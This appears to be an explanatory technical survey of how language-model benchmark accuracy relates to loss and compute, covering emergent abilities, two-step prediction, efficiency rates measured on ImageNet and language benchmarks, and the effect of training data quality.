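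Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Performance on long answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size when they required the whole answer to be right, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance on exact match, so the earlier zeros had come partly from tests with too few questions to detect rare successes.

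In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice answers. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others.

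The argument is strongest for arithmetic, where the researchers rescored identical outputs, and weaker as a general account. Du and colleagues tracked models during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and found that performance rose above chance at a particular loss whether they used accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. The Brier score improved before that point, but it was still no better than 0.75, the score for always giving four options equal probability. On this reading, the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers but could not yet identify the right ones. A smooth Brier curve is therefore not enough to show that an ability was growing all along.

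The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistical test that the 2023 paper applied to BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below the test's cut-off for emergence, despite the obvious jump from 20% to 90%. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, where it finds that jumps remain after the metric is changed.

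Experiments on small models have since found abrupt changes that scoring alone does not explain. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into separate clusters even when measured by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. These experiments show that real jumps are possible, but the models are far smaller than the language models people use, so the results do not establish that the famous jumps were real.

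### Equal loss, equal score

Much of the apparent suddenness disappears when accuracy is plotted against loss instead of model size. Xia and colleagues did this with Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share the same training data and tokenizer. They took checkpoints saved during training and tested them on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they plotted average accuracy against perplexity, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped. A small model trained long enough to match a large one on perplexity also matched it on the tasks.

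Their study of individual tokens suggests why. At a given perplexity, models of all sizes were improving on much the same tokens, and the larger models went through the same stages as the smaller ones before going further. Within a family of models that learn in the same order, the average loss therefore indicates what a model has already learned, even though the average itself contains no such detail.

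Accuracy on some tasks still began to improve late. On six that the researchers classed as breakthrough tasks, it climbed steeply once perplexity fell below 8. At the same point, the gap between right and wrong options began to widen in the two largest models. But accuracy rose smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the rise looks like a jump only when finished models are compared.

Du and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea in 2024. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested each checkpoint on twelve datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, of various sizes and on varying amounts of data. Models with the same loss again scored about the same. On eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from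 the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the maths test GSM8K), models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

With such a threshold, benchmark accuracy can fail to show efficiency gains. In these experiments, a method that lowers the loss from 2.5 to 2.3 counts as saving compute when efficiency is measured by loss, but it doesn't improve benchmark accuracy.

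The value of 2.2, like any loss per token, depends on the tokenizer and the mix of text. It corresponds to a perplexity of 9, which is probably close to the OPT threshold of 8 only by coincidence. Other abilities may also appear at about the same loss in models of different sizes. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found this for a much simpler ability, recalling and continuing a sequence from earlier in the input, in all models except the smallest.

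### Two-step prediction

If equal loss means equal accuracy, a laboratory can predict a model's score before training it. The laboratory trains small models, extrapolates their loss to the planned budget, and converts the predicted loss into accuracy with a second curve.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried this on 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three public datasets. For the second step they used

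average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on held-out web text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. At high loss the error stays close to ε, and each further fall in loss then removes more error than the last. The formula covers the floor and the climb of the S-curve but does not level off at a ceiling, which was reasonable for models of this size.

Small models that took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP altogether were enough to predict the average benchmark error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, although that model took 20 times as much compute to train. Predicting loss alone took only 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of small models, even for a run that used 300 times as much compute. Predicting error from loss needs bigger models, probably because the smallest score too close to random guessing to show how error changes with loss.

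The prediction was also for an average over 17 tasks, which Gadre and colleagues had selected from 46. They included a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance on it by ten points. They warned that errors on individual tasks could be hard to predict.

Meta's Llama 3 paper, from the same year, predicts accuracy without using loss on general text. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Meta first related training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. This skips the first and vaguest conversion in the chain. However, the fitted constants apply to only one benchmark, so researchers have to fit them again for each new one, a limitation that *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in a similar method.

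Either way, errors in the first step carry into the second, and the steep part of the curve magnifies them. If the true loss per token on the ten-token answer is 0.12 and the forecast was 0.10, the predicted accuracy is 37% and the actual accuracy is 30%. Near the ceiling, the same relative error (a true loss of 0.012 and a forecast of 0.010) makes the predicted accuracy less than two percentage points too high.

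### How often the mapping holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study and sorted them by the shape of their scaling curves. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped at some point, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

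That percentage is a good reason not to assume a smooth curve, but it probably understates how well loss predicts accuracy on tasks a model can do. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the original study had already excluded 29 of the tasks because its small models scored too close to chance. A model that is guessing produces a flat or noisy line. However, the models' small size does not explain why performance fell on some tasks.

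Whether accuracy follows a clear trend with loss also depends on how the experiment is set up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

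The most serious failure for measuring efficiency occurs when models are trained on different data. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene, models trained on two public corpora, C4 and RedPajama, lay on the same curve of accuracy against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss, presumably because they had seen little code and predicted it badly. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which corpus looked better.

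*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. The mapping from loss to accuracy is therefore most reliable among models trained on the same mix of data, on tasks they already do better than chance, and for averages over many tasks. It is least reliable for a single hard task and for models trained on different data, which the section after next covers in detail.

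### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Some newer work leaves loss out. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mix of web text, code and mathematics, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, they found that one simple formula fitted the results:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for guessing where necessary, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The equation can be rearranged to give the same curve as the one for exact-match answers, with A in place of n·k. But Krajewski and colleagues found it by fitting, and have no explanation for why it should also work for multiple-choice tests. They propose a version with a lower maximum accuracy for benchmarks with faulty questions.

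Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 1.5 percentage points. Two-step predictions from the same runs were off by 4.4 points when a straight line mapped loss to accuracy and by 4.7 when an S-curve did. They attribute these larger errors to inaccuracies building up over the two steps. Several loss measures tracked accuracy closely, so the choice of loss was not the cause.

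This is good evidence that accuracy can be as predictable as loss under favorable conditions. The extrapolation was short, and all the models followed one recipe. The fits also left out results less than five points above chance, so a laboratory can't use the formula to predict when its models will start to succeed at a task they all fail. Whether the formula applies also depends on the training data. When the team trained on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a later two-parameter law that is also limited to tasks on which models score above chance.

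*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, which contain detail that an average loss omits. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-curves fitted to loss. The improvement suggests that averaging causes part of the error in predictions based on loss. These forecasts are less useful for measuring efficiency, because they provide no simple curve from which to read how much compute an older method would have needed.

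Outside a single laboratory's experiments, the link between compute and accuracy is looser. Zhang and colleagues gathered results for thousands of open models and fitted an S-curve to the top 2% of post-trained models' scores at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest questions of the MATH benchmark. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's well, but on MATH the newer models kept scoring above it. Among base models, scores often did not rise with compute, and some models scored lower than others trained with less.

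## Rates measured by benchmark accuracy

Accuracy follows an S-curve as loss falls, but the shape of that curve alone doesn't make a rate of progress measured at a fixed score, such as 70% on an exam, differ from one measured at a fixed loss.

### When the two rates are equal

Suppose every model, old or new, has accuracy Q = g(L), where L is its pretraining loss and g always rises as L falls. Let C_old(L) and C_new(L) be the compute that the two methods need to reach a loss of L. A model reaches a target accuracy q exactly when its loss falls to L* = g⁻¹(q). Since g is the same for both methods, so is L*. The gain measured at accuracy q is therefore

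C_old(L*) / C_new(L*)

which is also the gain measured at loss L*. For example, if a score of 70% corresponds to a loss of 2.0, and a new method reaches a loss of 2.0 with a third of the compute, it also reaches 70% with a third of the compute. This is true however curved g is.

When the two kinds of rate do differ, the cause must be one of the following:

- The studies hold performance fixed at different levels, and the gain depends on scale.
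- Researchers use the wrong curve to convert points of accuracy into compute.
- The scores are so close to the floor or ceiling that g is almost flat and noise hides the differences.
- An innovation changes g itself, so that models with equal loss no longer have equal accuracy.

The measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the level of performance at which methods are compared. Suppose a new method arrives three years after an old one, and its loss falls with an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.08. If it saves a factor of 4 when the old method's budget is 10²¹ FLOP, it saves a factor of 25 at 10²⁵. A loss study at the smaller budget would report progress of 1.6 times per year, while a study using an exam hard enough to require the larger budget would report 2.9. Both would be right, and a loss study at the larger budget would also report 2.9. In practice, much of the measured progress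 comes from innovations whose gains grow with compute. Two of these, the Transformer and the new division of the budget between parameters and data, make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

### Converting points into compute

Researchers don't need g if they find an old and a new model with the same score. Usually the scores differ, and they have to convert the gap into compute with a fitted curve. A straight line is the simplest choice but can be badly wrong.

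Suppose methods really improve by a factor of 3 per year, and accuracy is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(z − z₀)))

where z is the natural logarithm of effective compute and z₀ is its value at 50% accuracy. At that midpoint, each unit of z adds accuracy at a rate of 0.125, or 12.5 points. Now suppose an analyst uses this slope everywhere. With training compute held constant, a year of progress raises z by ln 3, or about 1.10, and the analyst divides the resulting gain in accuracy by 0.125 to get back to compute:

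| Accuracy at start | Accuracy a year later | Gain in points | Apparent progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 19.1% | 7.1 | 1.8× |
| 50% | 63.4% | 13.4 | 2.9× |
| 75% | 83.9% | 8.9 | 2.0× |
| 88% | 92.7% | 4.7 | 1.46× |
| 95% | 97.1% | 2.1 | 1.2× |

Progress seems to slow as accuracy approaches the benchmark's maximum, even though the pace of research has not changed. The analyst can also overestimate progress. Estimating the slope from models near 88% accuracy, where it is only 0.053, and applying it to the year that began at 50% gives a rate of almost 13 times per year.

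Log-odds, ln(Q / (1 − Q)), fix the problem in this example because they increase linearly with z. The steps from 50% to 63.4% and from 88% to 92.7% are both 0.55 in log-odds. Dividing 0.55 by 0.5 gives 1.10, or about ln 3, so each step corresponds to a factor of 3.

Log-odds give the correct rate of efficiency gain only if the analyst knows the accuracy at which the curve levels off. Suppose mislabelled questions cap scores at 94%. A model that would have improved from 88% to 92.7% now improves from 82.7% to 87.1%. Ordinary log-odds then give a rate of 2.0 times per year, while log-odds adjusted for the cap give the correct rate of 3.

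They also cannot remove noise. On a test of 500 questions, one standard deviation of sampling error corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute at 50% accuracy, 1.5 at 95% and 2.5 at 99%. A year of threefold progress is therefore easy to see in the middle of the range but hard to distinguish from sampling error near the top.

### Image classification

The first widely used accuracy-based estimate came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained later architectures, mostly from public code, until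 each reached the target, and counted the operations. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 per year.

This estimate needs no curve for converting accuracy points into compute, because all the measurements were taken at the same score. Hernandez and Brown preferred it for that reason. They point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both add five points. In log-odds, the first gain is more than nine times as large.

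However, efficiency gains measured against a fixed target depend on the exact target and on the learning-rate schedule. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had reached 78.8% after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the target would have been 0.3 points lower and the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. Many of the newer networks first reached the target exactly when the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

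The method also misses efficiency gains made before anyone first reached the target. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, could have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more. Measuring from AlphaGo onward leaves out that gain. They therefore think the 44-fold figure may seriously underestimate progress in image classification. They found faster progress on other tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of about 4 times per year.

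Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published ImageNet results instead of retraining the networks. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess, and wrote it as a product of two S-curves:

accuracy = σ(c) · σ(d)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), c rises with the logarithm of compute and with the year, and d rises with the logarithm of the number of training images and with the year. They fitted the formula in log-odds, which avoids the straight-line error described above. If a is the coefficient on log compute and b is the coefficient on the year, the compute needed halves every (a/b) · ln 2 years. They estimated a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 per year, and the interval corresponds to factors from 1.4 to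 10.

The estimate applies to the c term. When Erdil and Besiroglu instead asked how fast the compute needed for a particular accuracy had fallen, the answer depended heavily on the accuracy they chose:

| Top-1 accuracy required | Halving time | Less compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
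| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The last figure is not a believable rate of progress, because old methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute. In the formula, accuracy can never exceed σ(d), so with a fixed set of images the compute required grows without limit as the target approaches that value. A loss formula with a separate term for data has the same property. Switching from accuracy to loss would therefore not fix the problem, which comes from choosing a target at the edge of what the old method could do.

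Erdil and Besiroglu think the low AlexNet target is one reason Hernandez and Brown found slower progress. It cannot be the main one, since Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%, close to AlexNet's top-1 accuracy of about 63%. Hernandez and Brown also got a halving time of 17 months, instead of 16, when they raised the target to 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the level of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. Newer software libraries, which benefit retrained old networks, are another suggested reason, but faster libraries mainly save time rather than operations. The simplest explanation may be uncertainty, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

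### Compute and scores in language models

Researchers have rarely been able to retrain old language models, so accuracy-based rates depend on how tightly scores follow compute. David Owen of Epoch AI examined this in 2024 with models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. His extrapolations over a tenfold increase in compute missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, by about 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points. On the S-curve in the example above, an error of 6 points at the midpoint corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute, and 18 points to a factor of 4.5. An average over many tasks can therefore reveal a year or two of progress that a single task often can't.

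Training practices can also change the relation between loss and score, which is a more serious problem. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models trained before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Around that date, developers began mixing instructions and exam-style questions into pretraining, or choosing data by how much it raised benchmark scores. This is legitimate, unlike leaking the test itself, but it prepares a model for the test's format.

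To remove the effect, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before each test. They used about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. The improvement in the best accuracy available at each level of compute also shrank to about a sixth of its former size on both.

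The question format also affected how much progress the same models appeared to show on the same questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use "cloze" scoring, which compares the probabilities of the possible answers without listing them in the prompt. With this scoring, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and had the models pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. Switching MMLU to cloze scoring cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than one.

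Such effects are large when measured in compute. In the usual MMLU format, the older models' accuracy began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Near the threshold, a small amount of fine-tuning had the same effect as a 23-fold increase in pretraining compute, or nearly three years of progress at 3 times per year.

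Whether to count this as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose. The newer base models score higher for their training compute, and anyone who uses them unmodified benefits. But a developer could have achieved the same gain in an old model with a tiny fraction of its training compute. A forecast will be too optimistic if it converts the raw MMLU gain into a multiple of pretraining compute and applies that multiple to unrelated tasks.

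### The best score at each level of compute

Zhang and colleagues offer the broadest test of whether accuracy per unit of compute has improved over time. They fit an S-curve, called a capability boundary, that is meant to lie above the scores of 98% of post-trained models at every level of pretraining compute. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up toward the highest scores.

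They did not use the highest score, since it tends to rise just because more people submit models, and a single outlier can set it. One model built on Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods. The first ran to June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it:

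| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied difficult reasoning | 70% | stable |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | stable |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 56% | stable |
| MuSR | reasoning in several steps | 54% | stable |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83% | rose early on |
| MATH, hardest level | competition mathematics | 54% | kept rising |

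On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, and at first on IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the boundary.

If the boundary doesn't move, reaching a given score on it takes as much compute as before. Taken literally, the measured efficiency gain on those four benchmarks is a factor of 1 per year, compared with 2.5 to 3 in the long-run estimates from loss. This is more surprising because the compute figure leaves out post-training, so better post-training could have raised the scores without increasing that figure. On these benchmarks, it did little to shift the boundary.

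There are two reasons not to take the factor of 1 literally. First, the periods are close together, so at 3 times per year, one quarter of progress is equivalent to only 1.3 times as much compute, which adds at most 3.4 points on the S-curve in the earlier example. Second, the test only weakly separates good fits from poor ones. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-shaped boundary missed its intended share by 2.2 percentage points in the following period, while a flat line, which does not vary with compute, missed by only 3.6.

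Most importantly, many of the newer models were not newly pretrained. The final period includes 197 models built on Llama 3 8B, and the first period already included 167. When developers fine-tune the same base again, its pretraining compute stays the same, so the comparison reflects fine-tuning more than better pretraining.

In a second test covering a longer period, Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The best of them still fell below the boundaries fitted to the earlier leaderboard, except on MATH. This makes it harder to attribute the stability to short periods. However, at least three quarters of the 1,346 new models that they list by base family descend from bases already on the leaderboard.

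Developers' priorities may explain part of the gap between these results and the estimates from loss. Many developers now train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. They may therefore use a better method to get the same score from a smaller model with the same training compute. The boundary reflects how developers used their compute, so it can stay still while the best achievable efficiency improves. The fine-tuning results from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. After fine-tuning every model on the task, they also found almost no advantage for newer models at equal compute, and they remark that the newer, heavily trained small models did well to match larger ones trained with the same compute.

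In mathematics, by contrast, the MATH boundary among later models rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement among models trained with less. Because the gain depends on scale, no single yearly factor describes it. Leaked test questions could in principle also raise the boundary. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in leading models by checking whether those released after the AIME 2025 mathematics competition did better on it than their scores on an older test would predict. The 90 models showed a small advantage that could easily have been due to chance, but this does not rule out a modest effect.

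On an older version of the same leaderboard, all six tests had saturated by the third period, and more compute still clearly raised the boundary only on MMLU. Researchers cannot work out how much compute a better method saves when extra compute no longer raises the score.

### Accuracy per parameter

Some of the fastest published rates use accuracy but hold model size fixed rather than training compute. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) define a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it actually has. To estimate the reference model's size, they trained small reference models, fitted a curve from size to the loss on benchmark answers, and fitted an S-curve from that loss to the score. They then inverted both curves to convert a score into a size, assuming that the reference model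 trains on 1 trillion tokens. Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a 12-fold increase per year.

This rate is a better guide to the falling cost of running a model than to savings in training compute, which it does not measure. By the usual approximation, 6ND, a model with half the parameters and twice the training tokens takes the same compute to train. If it matches the larger model's score, its density has doubled, but no training compute has been saved. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data, noting that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

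Zhang and colleagues' results show the same contrast between fixed size and fixed compute. They fitted the boundary separately by model size, and for models with 13 billion parameters it rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates, and from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH questions. These figures are rough because they are fitted values at the two ends of the data. Still, MMLU-Pro improved greatly at fixed size while its boundary at fixed compute hardly moved, as expected if developers were training models of a given size on much more data.

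Even at fixed size, an accuracy-based rate will be lower if more of the benchmark's questions test recall of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies the same idea to factual knowledge, using 100 open models released from September 2023 onwards. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 points of accuracy. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a given size should have gained about 15 points per year. They gained about 1.6, which is equivalent to increasing parameters by a factor of only 1.3 per year and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's explanation is that newer models make better use of the parameters that handle language and procedures, but do not store facts more compactly.

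## Better training data and the gains that loss does not register

Loss is always measured on a particular set of text. A model trained on more textbooks gets better at predicting textbooks and answering exam questions, but it may get no better, or even slightly worse, at predicting ordinary web pages. Better data can therefore change the relationship between loss and accuracy, in which case the gain measured by loss differs from the gain measured by task score.

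Suppose a laboratory trains two models of the same size on the same number of tokens. Mix A is 95% web pages and 5% textbooks, and mix B is 60% web pages and 40% textbooks. The laboratory tests both models on held-out web text and on the correct answers to science questions:

| Training mix | Loss on web text | Loss on science answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.05 | 1.60 |

Suppose also that, with mix A, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.05 on web text and by 0.10 on science answers. Switching to mix B then halves efficiency on web text, where it is one doubling behind, but raises efficiency 16-fold on science answers, where it is four doublings ahead. If the test text were nine parts web pages to one part science answers, the loss would be 2.900 with mix A and 2.905 with mix B, and the switch would seem to make almost no difference.

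Something close to this happens with real corpora. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained the same 417-million-parameter Transformer on about 8 billion tokens from each of three sources. C4 is a general web corpus, FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational value, and The Pile is a mixture that includes scientific papers, code and legal documents. They measured loss on five general texts and on the correct answers to five benchmarks:

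| Training data | Average loss on general texts | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Average loss on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.68 |

FineWeb-Edu and C4 are equally efficient by average loss on general text, and The Pile is better than both, but FineWeb-Edu is well ahead on the tasks. The Pile's low average loss comes from one of the five texts, a sample of The Pile itself. MMLU alone also accounts for 0.62 of the 0.74 gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 in the task average, and C4 is slightly better on HellaSwag.

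### What moves the relation between losses

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested which training choices change a model's task loss at a given general loss. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, varying one choice at a time, and plotted one loss against the other. Changing the training data moved the models onto a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve a little. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect, and the tokenizer had only a small one.

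Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that architecture mattered little when they compared Transformers with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Trained on The Pile, the two had the same average general loss, 3.41, and task losses of 4.68 and 4.70. The largest difference among the bigger models was on FineWeb-Edu, where Mamba's task loss was 0.16 lower although its general loss was slightly higher. That difference is small compared with the 0.74 difference between training corpora. The models they trained themselves were small, and they measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, so larger models might still show effects of architecture that these experiments missed.

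The curves have a simple form, which Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, had proposed after training 88 models on each of six datasets:

L_task = K · (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_task

L_train is the loss on the kind of text the model trained on, and E_train is its irreducible part. E_task is the task loss that would remain if a model learned its training data as well as possible. K and κ are fitted constants. For most downstream tasks κ was below 1, so successive equal drops in training loss lowered the task loss by increasing amounts. With K = 1 and κ = 0.7, lowering the reducible training loss (L_train − E_train) from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the task loss by 0.07, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the task loss by 0.11. When models trained on ordinary web text were tested on computer code, κ was above 1 and the returns diminished.

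E_task depends on the training data. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues extrapolated the curves to their limit, models trained on web text were still much worse at predicting code than models trained on code. If a new corpus brings the task loss below the old corpus's E_task, no amount of compute with the old corpus can match it, and the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. Better data therefore has a finite multiplier only for targets that the old data could eventually reach.

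That study used one architecture for all six datasets, so unlike the later study, it could not compare the effects of data and architecture. Its fits were also better for some tasks than others. Using eight small runs on a new dataset, its best method predicted a 3.3-billion-parameter model's loss on HellaSwag answers with an average error of 1.2%, but the error was 10% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

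### One recipe, many datasets

Researchers can measure how much better data helps by holding everything else fixed. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this through an open competition. Entrants select training text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web pages, then train a standard Transformer with prescribed settings. The organisers rank the datasets by the trained models' accuracy on up to 53 tasks. Their main score, CORE, is the average accuracy on 22 of these tasks, rescaled to correct for guessing, with a maximum of 100.

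Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens each. Models trained on four well-known public datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9. Filtering raised the score to 41.0. The filter was a simple text classifier that kept the 10% of documents most similar to a set of good examples, which were instruction-and-answer pairs and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When Wikipedia pages were the examples instead, the score was 35.7.

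The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score. A model trained on 140 billion tokens of it scored 44.1, while one trained on twice as much FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. Falcon, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, also scored 44.1 but had trained on a trillion tokens, about seven times as many as the DCLM model. On MMLU, however, the DCLM model scored 38% and Falcon 27%, so the gain measured there would be more than sevenfold. Falcon also used a different training recipe, so data may not explain the whole difference.

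Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to their data and trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 57.1 on CORE, close to the 57.6 of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. That ratio probably overstates the benefit of the data, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, where returns diminish steeply.

Two checks make the results more credible. Datasets ranked similarly at different scales, with a correlation of 0.84 between models of 412 million and 7 billion parameters, and 0.98 between 2.8 billion and 7 billion. This suggests that data that works well at a small scale usually works well at a larger one, but it does not show that the compute multiplier stays the same. Li and colleagues also removed training passages that overlapped with MMLU and HellaSwag and trained again. Scores rose slightly, so leaked questions are unlikely to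 explain the results. The models were weaker at code and mathematics, which the data selection had not targeted.

### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han compared improvements in data and in model recipes within one experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published training recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differed in features such as the optimizer, normalization, activation functions and how they encoded word order. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb. UltraFineWeb draws on far more of the web, and its makers filtered it with a classifier trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance.

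All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han measured the gains as follows:

1. They trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the model size at each budget that gave the lowest held-out loss on the training corpus.
2. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.
3. They plotted score against compute and found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or corpus reached the older one's score.
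4. They divided the older one's compute by that budget.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, changing the corpus reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and changing the recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, these are gains of 1.51 and 1.24 times per year. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

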